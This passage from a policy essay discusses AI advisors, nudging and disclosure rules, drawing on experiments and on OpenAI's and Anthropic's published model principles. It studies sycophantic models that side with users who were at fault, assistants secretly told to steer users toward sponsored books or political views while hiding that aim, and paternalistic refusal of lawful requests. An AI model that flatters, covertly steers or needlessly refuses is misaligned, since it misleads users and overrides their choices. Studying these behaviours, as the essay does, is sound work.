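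### Vaping and a risky investment

These objections are easier to weigh against two specific requests. In the first, an adult asks which vape to buy. In the second, a user asks an assistant to put their entire savings of $30,000 into a friend's new restaurant. The user thinks they have an even chance of getting $90,000 back and will otherwise lose everything. The assistant has good evidence that the chance is closer to one in four.

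| Response | Vaping | Savings | What it respects | What it overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complying | Recommends a device | Arranges the investment | The user's request | Nothing, but it leaves any mistaken belief in place |
| Informing | Recommends a device and explains the health risks | Explains the odds, then arranges the investment if the user still wants it | The request, and the user's interest in knowing the facts | At most, a wish not to hear them |
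| Discouraging | Urges the user not to vape before answering | Argues against the investment and asks for confirmation two days later | The user's final say | The user's wish to decide without pressure or delay |
| Refusing | Gives no advice on devices | Neither explains nor arranges the investment | The provider's view of the user's welfare | The user's decision, as far as the assistant can |

Erickson, who wants assistants to owe users fiduciary duties, would let them give information about vaping and warn of its risks, and would have them refuse only egregious requests. He suggests considering how severe and likely a harm is, whether it is acute or chronic, and whether it affects other people. Vaping causes harm gradually, and mostly to the person vaping. For a smoker who wants to quit, vaping may be the safer option, so refusing to discuss it could do more damage than answering, though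 a request from a 14-year-old would need to be judged differently.

The investment could ruin the user in a single step, and perhaps their children too, which justifies more resistance. The assistant should still inform the user first, because their response shows whether the disagreement is about facts or values. The investment returns $45,000 on average if the user's odds are right, but $22,500 if the assistant's are, which is $7,500 less than the user puts in. If the user withdraws on learning this, they had made a factual mistake, and the assistant corrected it without overriding anything they cared about. If they still want to go ahead, they may value the friendship, or the chance of owning part of a restaurant, more than the assistant expected.

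The assistant may reasonably say once that it thinks the user's plan is unwise, as a good friend would. Repeating the objection every evening would be closer to nagging. A two-day delay on a payment the user can't get back is also defensible, unless the user would lose the opportunity by waiting. A user can go elsewhere if one provider refuses outright to help, but if the few largest providers all refused, they would come close to banning a lawful choice without a vote in any legislature.

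### OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules

Providers already have to settle such cases, and some publish the principles they train their models to follow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) included the aim to "maximize users’ autonomy" as far as was safe and feasible. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a version reorganised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

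In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI now warns that a model which "privately decides what someone “really” wants" undermines human agency. But it also rejects following instructions only literally or seeking immediate approval. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model is allowed to point out that they might regret it, but not to treat its prediction of what they will eventually want "as a decision the user has already made".

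In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh users' long-term wellbeing as well as their immediate wishes, and to respect decisions that are the user's to make. It criticises both moralising and flattery. When a lawful activity endangers only the person who asks for help with it, Claude should generally favour that person's autonomy. Anthropic considers reliance on Claude acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, so writing code for someone is fine unless they have said they want to learn to program.

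Both companies would probably want an assistant to answer the adult's question about vapes and to speak frankly about the restaurant. They differ more in method. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's principles and rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. Rules are easier for an outsider to test, but a model with good judgement may do better in situations that nobody foresaw. Anthropic's test of reflective endorsement is also harder for the model to apply, because it has to predict what a person would approve of. OpenAI warns its models not to mistake that kind of prediction for a decision.

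Neither document settles the hard cases. Mowshowitz complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about real conflicts between the values. Publishing rules also doesn't guarantee that models will follow them. *SpecEval* (2025) points to an April 2025 update that made one of OpenAI's models excessively sycophantic, although the company's rules prohibited sycophancy. The rules protect users only until the provider changes them, as with a promise about advertising.

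### Five possible limits on nudging

Legislators could allow advisors to nudge people for their own good but limit how they do it. The limits below would apply when an advisor tries to move a user towards one option. It could still state relevant facts and answer questions.

*The user sets the aims.* An advisor could nudge only towards an aim that the user has stated or confirmed, and would have to ask before acting on an aim it had inferred. This would hold providers to a principle that defenders of nudging often invoke. A review of Sunstein's books in The New York Review of Books describes nudging as mild paternalism "about means, not ends". The limit would also settle whether an engine should count a car's damage to the climate by default or only if the buyer asks, which Sunstein leaves open. But people have many aims, and these conflict. Someone who has told an assistant that they want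 to save money and enjoy life has authorised a nudge in either direction, and the assistant picks one whenever it decides which aim to mention. Asking users to rank their aims would help with large decisions but be tiresome for small ones.

*The user consents to nudging.* Providers would have to ask for this consent separately from their terms of service and for each subject, so that a user could accept nudges about exercise and decline them about money. They could not withhold the rest of the service from people who declined. In an abstract published by The Living Library, Sunstein argues that "choice architecture cannot be avoided", so no provider could satisfy a user who declined every nudge. Legislators could address this objection by requiring consent only for nudges that use personal data to change a user's choice. Users who did not consent would see options in an order they had picked,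 such as by price.

*The advisor makes the nudge visible.* When it nudges, the advisor would have to state which option it favours, why, and what personal information it used. The assistant in the earlier example would have to disclose that it mentioned the grandchildren to discourage snacking. Experiments could partly settle whether people make good use of such disclosures. Even if they do, a model's explanation of its own wording may be wrong, and its developer may be unable to check it. Users would then trust the advice more because of an inaccurate explanation. A regulator could reduce this risk by testing whether the advice changes when the stated reason no longer applies.

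*The user can easily reverse the nudge.* Rejecting a nudge would take no more effort than accepting it, and the user could switch off future nudges of the same kind with one instruction. But some people want obstacles. A gambler might ask an agent to block betting sites for six months and ignore any pleas to unblock them. A rule that guaranteed instant reversal would deny the gambler this help. The rule could make an exception for restrictions that users choose, and let them lift these after a short waiting period. That would deal with most such cases. Easy reversal also does little for people who stay with a default through inertia, as Sunstein observes of workers whose employers enrol them in unsuitable pension plans.

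*The provider does not profit from the nudge.* This limit would require that the provider and its partners earn the same whichever option the user chooses. An assistant could still urge someone to save, but not if its provider earned a fee for opening the savings account. Taken literally, the limit would prohibit almost all good advice, because satisfied users renew their subscriptions. It would also stop a bank from encouraging customers to build up an emergency fund, even though both would benefit. A narrower version would cover only income that depends on the option chosen, such as commissions and profits on the provider's own products. A regulator could check this from contracts and accounts. But the narrower version would not apply to the case of the healthier chair, since neither seller pays the agent's provider. The user would have to rely on the first limit, which requires the agent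 to ask whether they care about back support before spending another $25 on it.

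## How far AI advice changes what people decide, and in whose interest

Limits on nudging are worth having only if assistants change what people do. Warnings about AI advisors tend to combine three claims: that people follow the advice, that it serves someone else, and that people end up worse off or less able to choose for themselves. Writers often cite evidence for one claim as if it supported all three. But an assistant that gets someone to see a doctor about a lump has influenced them without harming them, and a user steered to a paying seller may still get a good product. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 provide good evidence that people follow AI advice and that a company could use it to steer them, but the evidence that people end up worse off is much weaker.

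### Do people act on personal advice?

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest controlled trial of personal advice, run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. A representative UK sample of 2,302 people talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5 per cent of the hobby group.

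The gap of 16 points is more informative than the 75.6 per cent, because the hobby group shows how readily people report following a chatbot's suggestions on any subject. Even so, the gap doesn't measure how many people changed their decisions. Someone the model told to exercise more may already have been planning to, and the trial had no group that thought about the same problem alone or discussed it with a friend. But people were somewhat more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, so they probably weren't just carrying out existing plans.

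People were not much more cautious about following the AI's advice when more was at stake. Among those with the most serious problems, 62 per cent still reported following it. Giving the model personal details about the user raised the share who reported following its advice only from 73.6 to 77.7 per cent.

The advice had no lasting effect on well-being compared with a chat about hobbies. People who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse straight afterwards, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. Those who followed the advice felt better than those who didn't, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies, so people whose lives are already improving may simply be more likely to act on suggestions. The trial relied on people's own reports and on a single conversation. A filter also replaced potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them. Without it, 22 of the 2,302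 participants would have received at least one.

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett found that participants changed their minds about everyday moral dilemmas as much after AI advice as after human advice, even though they rated human advisers as more trustworthy. But few people adopted badly justified advice, according to a summary of that work in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026).

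Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind also studied repeated use, by having 992 people discuss relationships with a model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. How close participants felt to the model, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on whether the model knew anything about them. A law that restricted only personalisation would therefore leave much of this attachment in place. But everyone in the trial used AI, so the results can't show how their relationships or habits would have changed without it.

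### What makes an assistant persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models with 76,977 UK adults. The models were told to argue for set positions on 707 political issues, unlike GPT-4o in the advice trial, which had no instruction to promote a particular option. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Averaged across versions of the experiment, they moved about 9 points further toward the model's position than a control group.

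Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. The researchers also trained a second model to predict which of several draft replies would change someone's mind most, and used it to pick each reply. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, as much as one version of GPT-4o. A company therefore wouldn't need a leading model to build a persuasive assistant.

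Personal information never added more than one point. This is somewhat reassuring about hypernudging, which depends on fitting the message to the person. But the result may not fully apply to shopping, because a product recommendation depends far more on the buyer's needs than an argument about rail fares does.

The most persuasive models were less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 per cent of the time when told to argue from information, and 78 per cent of the time otherwise. Persuasion depended on the number of claims. Falsehood doesn't seem to have contributed, because telling a model to invent facts didn't make it more persuasive.

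A later set of experiments supports this explanation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 6,923 people held text conversations with AI models or human persuaders. The AI models moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held a model to human message lengths and typing speeds, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against the AI. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones.

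AI persuasion also affects how much people donate and whether they take political action. When participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and an AI model raised it by about 21. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), which involved 14,779 people, AI persuasion increased the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. But there was no sign of a correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour, so studies of opinion are a poor guide to what people will do or buy.

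Most of the change in opinion fades. In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained after a month. In the comparison with human experts, the AI effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. Fading protects voters better than shoppers, because a voter has time to reconsider before an election, while a shopper who buys something during the conversation has to return it to undo the decision.

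### Persuasion in ordinary use

All these experiments paid people to have a conversation on a chosen subject. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use an assistant for their own purposes. They built a chatbot similar to ChatGPT, which 3,160 participants used normally for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot was secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally.

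The secret campaign moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. A single openly persuasive conversation, which the researchers gave to another group at the end, moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the secret campaign shifted support by about 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance, and the open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

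Part of the reason is that 40 per cent of the targeted users never had a conversation in which basic income came up. If the instructions had no effect on those users, the average effect on everyone else was

0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057 standard deviations,

which is still less than a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. Brief asides about basic income, averaging two or three conversations per person, did little even when people saw them. And the researchers had to add an economic news story and suggested topics partway through to reach that many people.

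This is the best evidence against alarm about AI persuasion, but it applies less well to advice. An assistant told to promote basic income has to wait for a relevant topic to come up, whereas someone who asks which chair to buy has already raised the topic. A side experiment in the same study came closer to that situation. Velez and colleagues asked participants to discuss social media with the chatbot and gave some of them a version that presented social media favourably. This version shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. A slanted answer to a question the user has raised therefore seems to change attitudes much more than a hint in a conversation about something else.

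### Steering shoppers towards sponsored books

The clearest test of commercial steering is *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). In this experiment, 2,012 US readers of ebooks chose a book to receive from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to an assistant running on one of five leading models.

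| How the participant found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after learning about the sponsorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Assistant that listed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Assistant told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
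| Assistant told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Only 22.3 per cent of people who used the openly persuasive assistant reported any bias. Participants who noticed no bias got a detection score of zero. For the others, the score was the share of the books they named as promoted that really were sponsored. Visible labels did little to reduce the steering.

Chat alone made little difference. Instructing the models to persuade added 34 points, and all five did so about equally well. They praised the sponsored books, but adding caveats about the rival books and describing those rivals flatly were the best predictors of success. The agent in the tailored framing also adds caveats about the cheaper shop. The researchers did not assign these habits at random, so they can't be sure which habits caused the extra choices.

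Readers whom an assistant had steered seemed to value their books as much as the others did. Salvi and colleagues let each participant swap the book for $1, and between 30 and 39 per cent kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), a study of simulated shopping, rightly warns that people's choice of product does not measure how much they benefit.

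The experiment could hardly have found a large loss. The assistant's search tool returned the five closest matches to each request and marked one of them as sponsored, so a steered reader still got roughly what they had asked for. A real sponsor might be selling a much poorer match. Participants also didn't pay for the books, so they couldn't overpay, whereas in the $450 purchase the extra $25 is the whole loss. The swap was also a crude measure of value, since most people preferred a dollar to any book.

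The last column of the table resembles the test of informed endorsement, in which people judge a choice again after learning how it came about. With the persuasive assistants, about 5 in every 100 participants, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book until then, gave it up when they learned of the sponsorship. Their earlier approval had depended on not knowing about it. Most of the others stood by their choice, which suggests either that the steering did them little harm or that persuasion keeps working after people learn about it.

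Shoppers may have a simple defence against biased recommendations. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that adding about twenty words to the user's request removed the bias towards sponsored products in all twelve models tested, except when the products were harmful. That exception matters for policy because teaching users to ask better questions doesn't protect them from harmful products. The defence also depends on users suspecting bias, and most readers in the book experiment did not.

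No study here shows that a large provider secretly gives its assistant such instructions. The book experiment shows what would happen if one did.

### Agents that sellers can steer

An agent can favour a seller even when its provider has no deal with anyone. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested three models in a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows and randomised their positions, prices, ratings and badges. The models chose a product 500 times in each of eight categories.

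In the study's statistical model, which also accounts for price, ratings and badges, Claude Sonnet 4 was about 3.4 times as likely to choose a product in the top row as an identical one directly below it. The figure was 2.8 for GPT-4.1 and 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling an agent to ignore position did not eliminate this effect.

The agents avoided products with a "Sponsored" tag and preferred those with an "Overall Pick" badge, so whoever awards the badges can influence what agents buy. They also made obvious mistakes. When one product was slightly cheaper than seven otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9 per cent of the time. Sellers could exploit such weaknesses. When the researchers had another AI system rewrite a product's description to appeal to the agents, the product's share of purchases rose by 2.5 to 6 percentage points on average.

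A duty of loyalty would not obviously cover these purchases, because the provider gains nothing from them. A duty of care might, if the provider knew that the order of products on a page could determine what its agent bought and did nothing about it. The exact figures are of little use now, because the models date from 2025 and an update to Gemini during the study reversed which row it tended to choose from. This instability is also a problem for regulators, since a test of one version may reveal little about the next. The study is further limited because the mock shop had no detailed product pages and the agents were buying for someone who had stated no preferences.

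### Flattery and other people

An AI advisor can be sycophantic even when nobody is using it to sell anything. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with people who gave advice online. The models endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49 per cent more often than the people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts whose writers the forum had blamed. The models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of these cases. Because of how the posts were chosen, the forum's own figure was zero, so the comparison makes people look stricter than they are. But 51 per cent is still high for cases where readers agreed that the writer was at fault.

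The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or a more candid one. On a seven-point scale, people who got the sycophantic model rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise mend the relationship. They also trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. An exploratory analysis in the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues suggests that one reason for the change in attitude towards the conflict is that the sycophantic model's replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

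The experiment measured intentions after one conversation, and nobody checked who later apologised. It also had no group without an AI model, so some of the difference may come from the candid model making people more willing to apologise than they would have been without it.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic model with a neutral one over three weeks, with 1,364 people. Those who used the sycophantic model became nearly as inclined to take personal problems to it as to friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference is small. A randomly chosen person from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than one from the neutral group about 56 per cent of the time. The sycophantic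 group spent as much time with other people as before.

In a separate test, 500 people tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging models, and 54.6 per cent chose the sycophantic one as the model they most wanted to keep using. They mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. Competition will not correct sycophancy if customers choose it, though the 45 per cent who preferred another model would be a sizeable market for a more candid assistant.

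### Dependence in real conversations

Experiments can't show how often serious cases occur. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for them in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. The team, which included Anthropic staff, used AI models to classify the conversations so that no researcher had to read them. They counted a user as disempowered if the user came to hold false beliefs, made value judgements that were not really their own, or acted against their own values.

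A conversation usually doesn't reveal what the user went on to believe or do, so the main figures measure only the potential for harm. About 1 in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, as when Claude confirmed a user's belief that government agents were stalking them. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, there were signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018 per cent there were signs that the user had acted against their own values. Some users had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

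Sharma and colleagues consider the rates of actual harm a likely lower bound, because few people return to a chatbot to report that its advice went wrong. False positives could also make the reported rates too high. If the classifier wrongly flagged 1 harmless conversation in 2,000, that alone would produce a rate of 0.05 per cent, most of the figure for severe potential. When the team checked the classifier against human ratings, over 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of the human ones on a scale with only four levels.

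Even at a rate of 0.076%, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe potential to distort users' beliefs. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received more approval than average. A company that trained its model on such ratings would reward some of the most worrying conversations.

The study doesn't measure whether people lose the ability to choose. Its definition covers what happens in a given situation, and the researchers explicitly exclude skills people can do without, such as navigating by the stars. Most evidence on lost ability comes from other work, such as the experiment in which students who had access to ChatGPT did worse on a later mathematics exam. No trial here tested whether people who had delegated their decisions for months could still make them well.

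### Advice that improves decisions

The same persuasive power can correct mistakes. Across nine trials that Velez and colleagues cite, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, a larger effect than that of the open conversation about basic income. A model that gives a believer detailed counter-evidence is steering them, but it seems unlikely to leave them worse off. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that other researchers have used AI to talk people into conspiracy theories. Limiting how persuasive an assistant may be would prevent both kinds of persuasion, which is a reason to regulate accuracy and conflicts of interest instead.

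AI advice can also reduce common errors of judgement. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) tested this with 3,793 adults in the UK and the US. Participants faced four scenarios, each built around a known bias, such as the sunk-cost effect (continuing with a bad project because of money already spent) or the decoy effect (finding an option more attractive when a similar but inferior one is added). Some participants got no AI help, some could click for advice, some saw it automatically, and some saw advice that encouraged them to reflect.

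AI advice reduced bias in some cases, depending on the bias and how the assistant presented its help. This partly supports Sunstein's idea of choice engines, but it also means that offering an assistant is not enough to make people decide better. The decisions were hypothetical, so it is unclear whether people would choose better with their own money.

Ordinary advice also looks fairly safe in the trials. In the study by Luettgau and colleagues, 0.09 per cent of GPT-4o's messages were potentially harmful, and a filter removed these before users saw them. Users whose model had information about their circumstances reported slightly better well-being weeks later than users whose model had none, so a strict limit on personal data could make advice worse. None of these trials measured the largest promised benefit, which is the money and time saved by agents that compare prices and claim refunds.

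### How urgent regulation is, and the missing trial

The case for acting soon is strongest for hidden commercial steering. Five leading models could do it when instructed, and nearly four in five people did not notice it, so waiting for complaints makes little sense. Legislators could at least require providers to record their commercial instructions and the options their agents considered.

The evidence doesn't justify emergency limits on persuasion in general. Secret political persuasion barely worked in ordinary use, and the UK AI Security Institute has reported little evidence so far that anyone uses conversational AI for malicious persuasion at scale. Sycophancy is an intermediate case because its average effects are modest, but competition is unlikely to remove it and in rare cases it can be very serious.

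The evidence lacks a long trial in which people spend their own money. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to shop for six months without an agent, with an agent funded only by its users, or with one that earns commissions from sellers. They would compare what each person paid with the best offer available at the time, and ask which purchases people still endorsed after learning who had paid for the advice. Comparing the first group with the other two would show whether agents help, and comparing the two agent groups would show the effect of the conflict of interest. Everyone would then shop alone for a few weeks, so researchers could test whether using an agent had made people worse at shopping.

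Such a trial need not be enormous. A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups is that each needs about 16 × (s/d)² people, where s is the standard deviation of the outcome and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. If overpayment over six months had a standard deviation of $200 and a difference of $40 mattered, each group would need 16 × 5² = 400 people. Velez and colleagues kept several times that number using their own chatbot for three months, so researchers could run the trial without a provider's permission. Researchers would need providers' records to find out what the agents already on the market do.

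## Does disclosure protect people who rely on an advisor?

Disclosure protects users only if they discount the advice by roughly the right amount and the advisor does not respond by pushing harder. Experiments with human advisors give little reason to expect either. Article 26 of the Digital Fairness Act relies on disclosure to alert users when an assistant is steering them, which most readers in the book experiment did not notice.

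### Coins and houses

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), students estimated the value of coins in a jar. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and earned more for accurate estimates. Advisors examined the jar closely and suggested a value. Some advisors earned more when the estimate was accurate, others when it was too high. One group of estimators saw a note in large type under the suggestion, disclosing that the advisor gained from a high estimate.

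In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same researchers repeated the test with 261 people, using the sale prices of four Pittsburgh houses. Advisors knew what comparable homes had sold for and had to write the disclosure by hand. The averages below come from Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, and cover only the pairs in which the advisor gained from a high estimate.

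| | Coins, conflict hidden | Coins, conflict disclosed | Houses, conflict hidden | Houses, conflict disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor's suggestion above their own private estimate | $3.32 | $7.10 | $31,351 | $51,562 |
| Gap between the suggestion and the estimator's answer | $5.17 | $7.64 | $11,216 | $25,609 |
| Estimator's answer | $16.81 | $18.14 | $221,209 | $229,605 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.59 | $1.25 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

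In the house experiment, disclosure raised advisors' suggestions by about $19,000, but estimators discounted them by only about $14,000 more. Estimators who were told of the conflict earned over a third less than those who were not. The coin experiment gives weaker evidence, because the fall in estimators' earnings narrowly missed statistical significance. With disclosure, the average estimate almost exactly matched the jars' average value of $18.16, but individual estimates were off by $6.69, compared with $5.14 without disclosure. Estimators knew they should discount the advice but did not know by how much. Later replication supports the effect on advisors more firmly than the effect on estimators' answers.

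The same arithmetic applies to the chair. Suppose an agent with a secret deal costs its user $25. Once it has to disclose the deal, it pushes offers that cost $40 too much on average. Users who have read the notice turn down enough of them to save $10 on average, so they lose $30, which is $5 more than before. Disclosure helps only if users' added caution saves them more than the added bias costs them, which is $15 here. If the bias had stayed at $25, the same $10 saving would have cut the loss to $15.

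Whether disclosure protects users therefore depends a lot on whether software would also push harder after disclosure. Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why human advisors do. They exaggerate because they expect clients to discount their advice, and they feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. Guilt is unlikely to influence a shopping agent, though it may influence the staff who design one. But an agent could come to exaggerate without anyone intending it. If notices make users reluctant to buy and the provider keeps training its agent to increase sales, training will favour whatever wording overcomes that reluctance.

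### Pressure to comply

People can distrust advice and still follow it. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) recruited 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh. Half chose between two die rolls, each with its own list of small prizes, and the other half advised them. Choosers could see both lists, and roll A had much better prizes. But some advisors would get a roll of their own only if the chooser picked B.

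When these advisors recommended B without disclosing their interest, 53 per cent of choosers followed the advice. When the advisors had to disclose in writing that they would gain, 81 per cent of choosers followed it, although they trusted it less. The disclosure made the advice seem like a request for a favour, which choosers had to grant or refuse in front of the advisor. Choosers felt less pressure if the disclosure came from someone else, or if they could decide in private or change their minds later.

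Someone using an assistant on a phone already meets one of these conditions, because they decide alone. Refusing the $450 chair also costs a company its commission, which is less awkward than disappointing a stranger face to face. The effect is therefore probably weaker with AI, except perhaps among people attached to a companion chatbot. The finding about second thoughts is still useful, because a notice delivered with the chair, stating the commission and the $425 price elsewhere, would reach the buyer while they could still return it.

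### When disclosure helped

The advisors in these experiments could not avoid their conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let some advisors refuse it. Advisors knew how many dots in a large grid were filled in, while the people they advised had to estimate the total after seeing only a small part of the grid. When the conflict was unavoidable, disclosure backfired again. Advice averaged 92 dots too high with disclosure, compared with 29 without it.

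In the next experiment, advisors chose between $5 for an accurate estimate and $10 for one that was far too high. When the choice would stay secret, 63 per cent took the $10 deal, which gave them a conflict of interest. When they would have to disclose it, 33 per cent did, and the average earnings of the people they advised rose from $0.71 to $1.73. Advisors who turned down the $10 deal mostly gave ethical reasons, and on average they earned less than those who took it.

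This is the best experimental support for Article 26, because a provider can give up commissions. It is only indirect, since a company that depends on commissions has more to lose than a volunteer with $10 at stake. But *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports a similar pattern in research on health and safety warnings, where the benefits came more often from the behaviour of those who had to disclose than from the behaviour of those they informed.

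Professional norms may also matter. In an interview published by Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Sah said that practising doctors and financial advisers, unlike research participants playing a role, gave better advice when they had to disclose a conflict. Disclosure seemed to remind them of what their profession expected. It is unclear what would have the same effect on an AI model trained to sell.

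A second opinion can also help, but Loewenstein and colleagues found that people weighed two opinions sensibly only when they knew which advisor had a conflict of interest, the conflicted advice was plainly biased, and both opinions arrived together. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, similarly criticise experiments that favour disclosure for often making it unrealistically clear that the advisor is lying. A doctor or a shopping agent with a conflict may give advice that sounds reasonable.

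### Labels that identify an AI

Telling people that they are dealing with an AI, as the EU's AI Act now requires, does very little to protect them from persuasion. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), policy messages shifted readers' views by almost 10 points. The shift did not differ significantly whether the messages were labelled as AI-written, labelled as human-written or unlabelled, although about 95 per cent of those who saw a label believed it.

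Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested two kinds of disclosure in live conversations. Their chatbot argued for one of 60 policies with each of 1,500 UK adults. It shifted opinion by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent AI label. The shift was only 6.3 points in a third group, which saw a card that also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

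Participants learned nothing new from the AI label, since at least 98 per cent in every group knew they had talked to a chatbot. The card gave them new information by revealing an order to deceive. That is far more alarming than a bland notice that a provider "may earn a commission", which could do much less. Participants saw the card only once, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that its effect may fade with repetition. They also want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit, because a company could misreport its instructions.

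### Advertising labels and revealed nudges

Advertising labels performed worse in the book experiment. Salvi and colleagues warned one group that the assistant would promote some books, and labelled each of those books "Sponsored". In that group 55.5 per cent chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2 per cent of those who got the same sales talk without a warning, a difference that could be due to chance. The results are consistent with a reduction of up to about 12 points, but even that would undo only a little over a third of the increase from persuasion.

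When the researchers revealed at the end which books were sponsored, the share of readers keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the labelled group, as it did in the two groups that had received the sales talk without labels. The labelled group had had this information all along, but some of them apparently took it in only when the researchers explained it.

The provider also decides what its labels look like, unless the law specifies this. In June 2026 OpenAI changed the "Sponsored" label on ChatGPT's adverts to "Ad" and moved it from the top left of the box to the right of each advert, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads Drops Sponsored Label For Ad Label* (2026). The change may be harmless, but providers are poor judges of whether people notice a label if they earn more when people overlook it.

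The book experiment also gives some evidence on whether a nudge still works once people know about it. The assistant that listed sponsored books first without praising them came close to an ordinary nudge, and most of its users who had kept their book still kept it once they knew. An experiment by Cain and Moore, described in Cain's dissertation, revealed the influence beforehand. For each factual question, 112 students received a suggested answer that was 50 per cent too high or too low. For the US population, then 281 million, the suggestion was 422 million or 141 million. Some students were told that the suggestion came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, and others that it was random. These warnings did not significantly change how far the suggestion pulled their answers.

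Neither experiment tested a default, such as automatic enrolment in a pension, so the evidence on nudges is thin. It suggests that an advisor could disclose that it put the healthier chair first and the nudge would still keep most of its effect. That would suit people who want the nudge, but a rule requiring disclosure would then give limited protection to people who don't.

### Warnings about flattery and error

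In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that took their side. One group saw no label, and a second saw a banner that only identified the chatbot as AI. A third group read that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and a fourth also read that this harms relationships.

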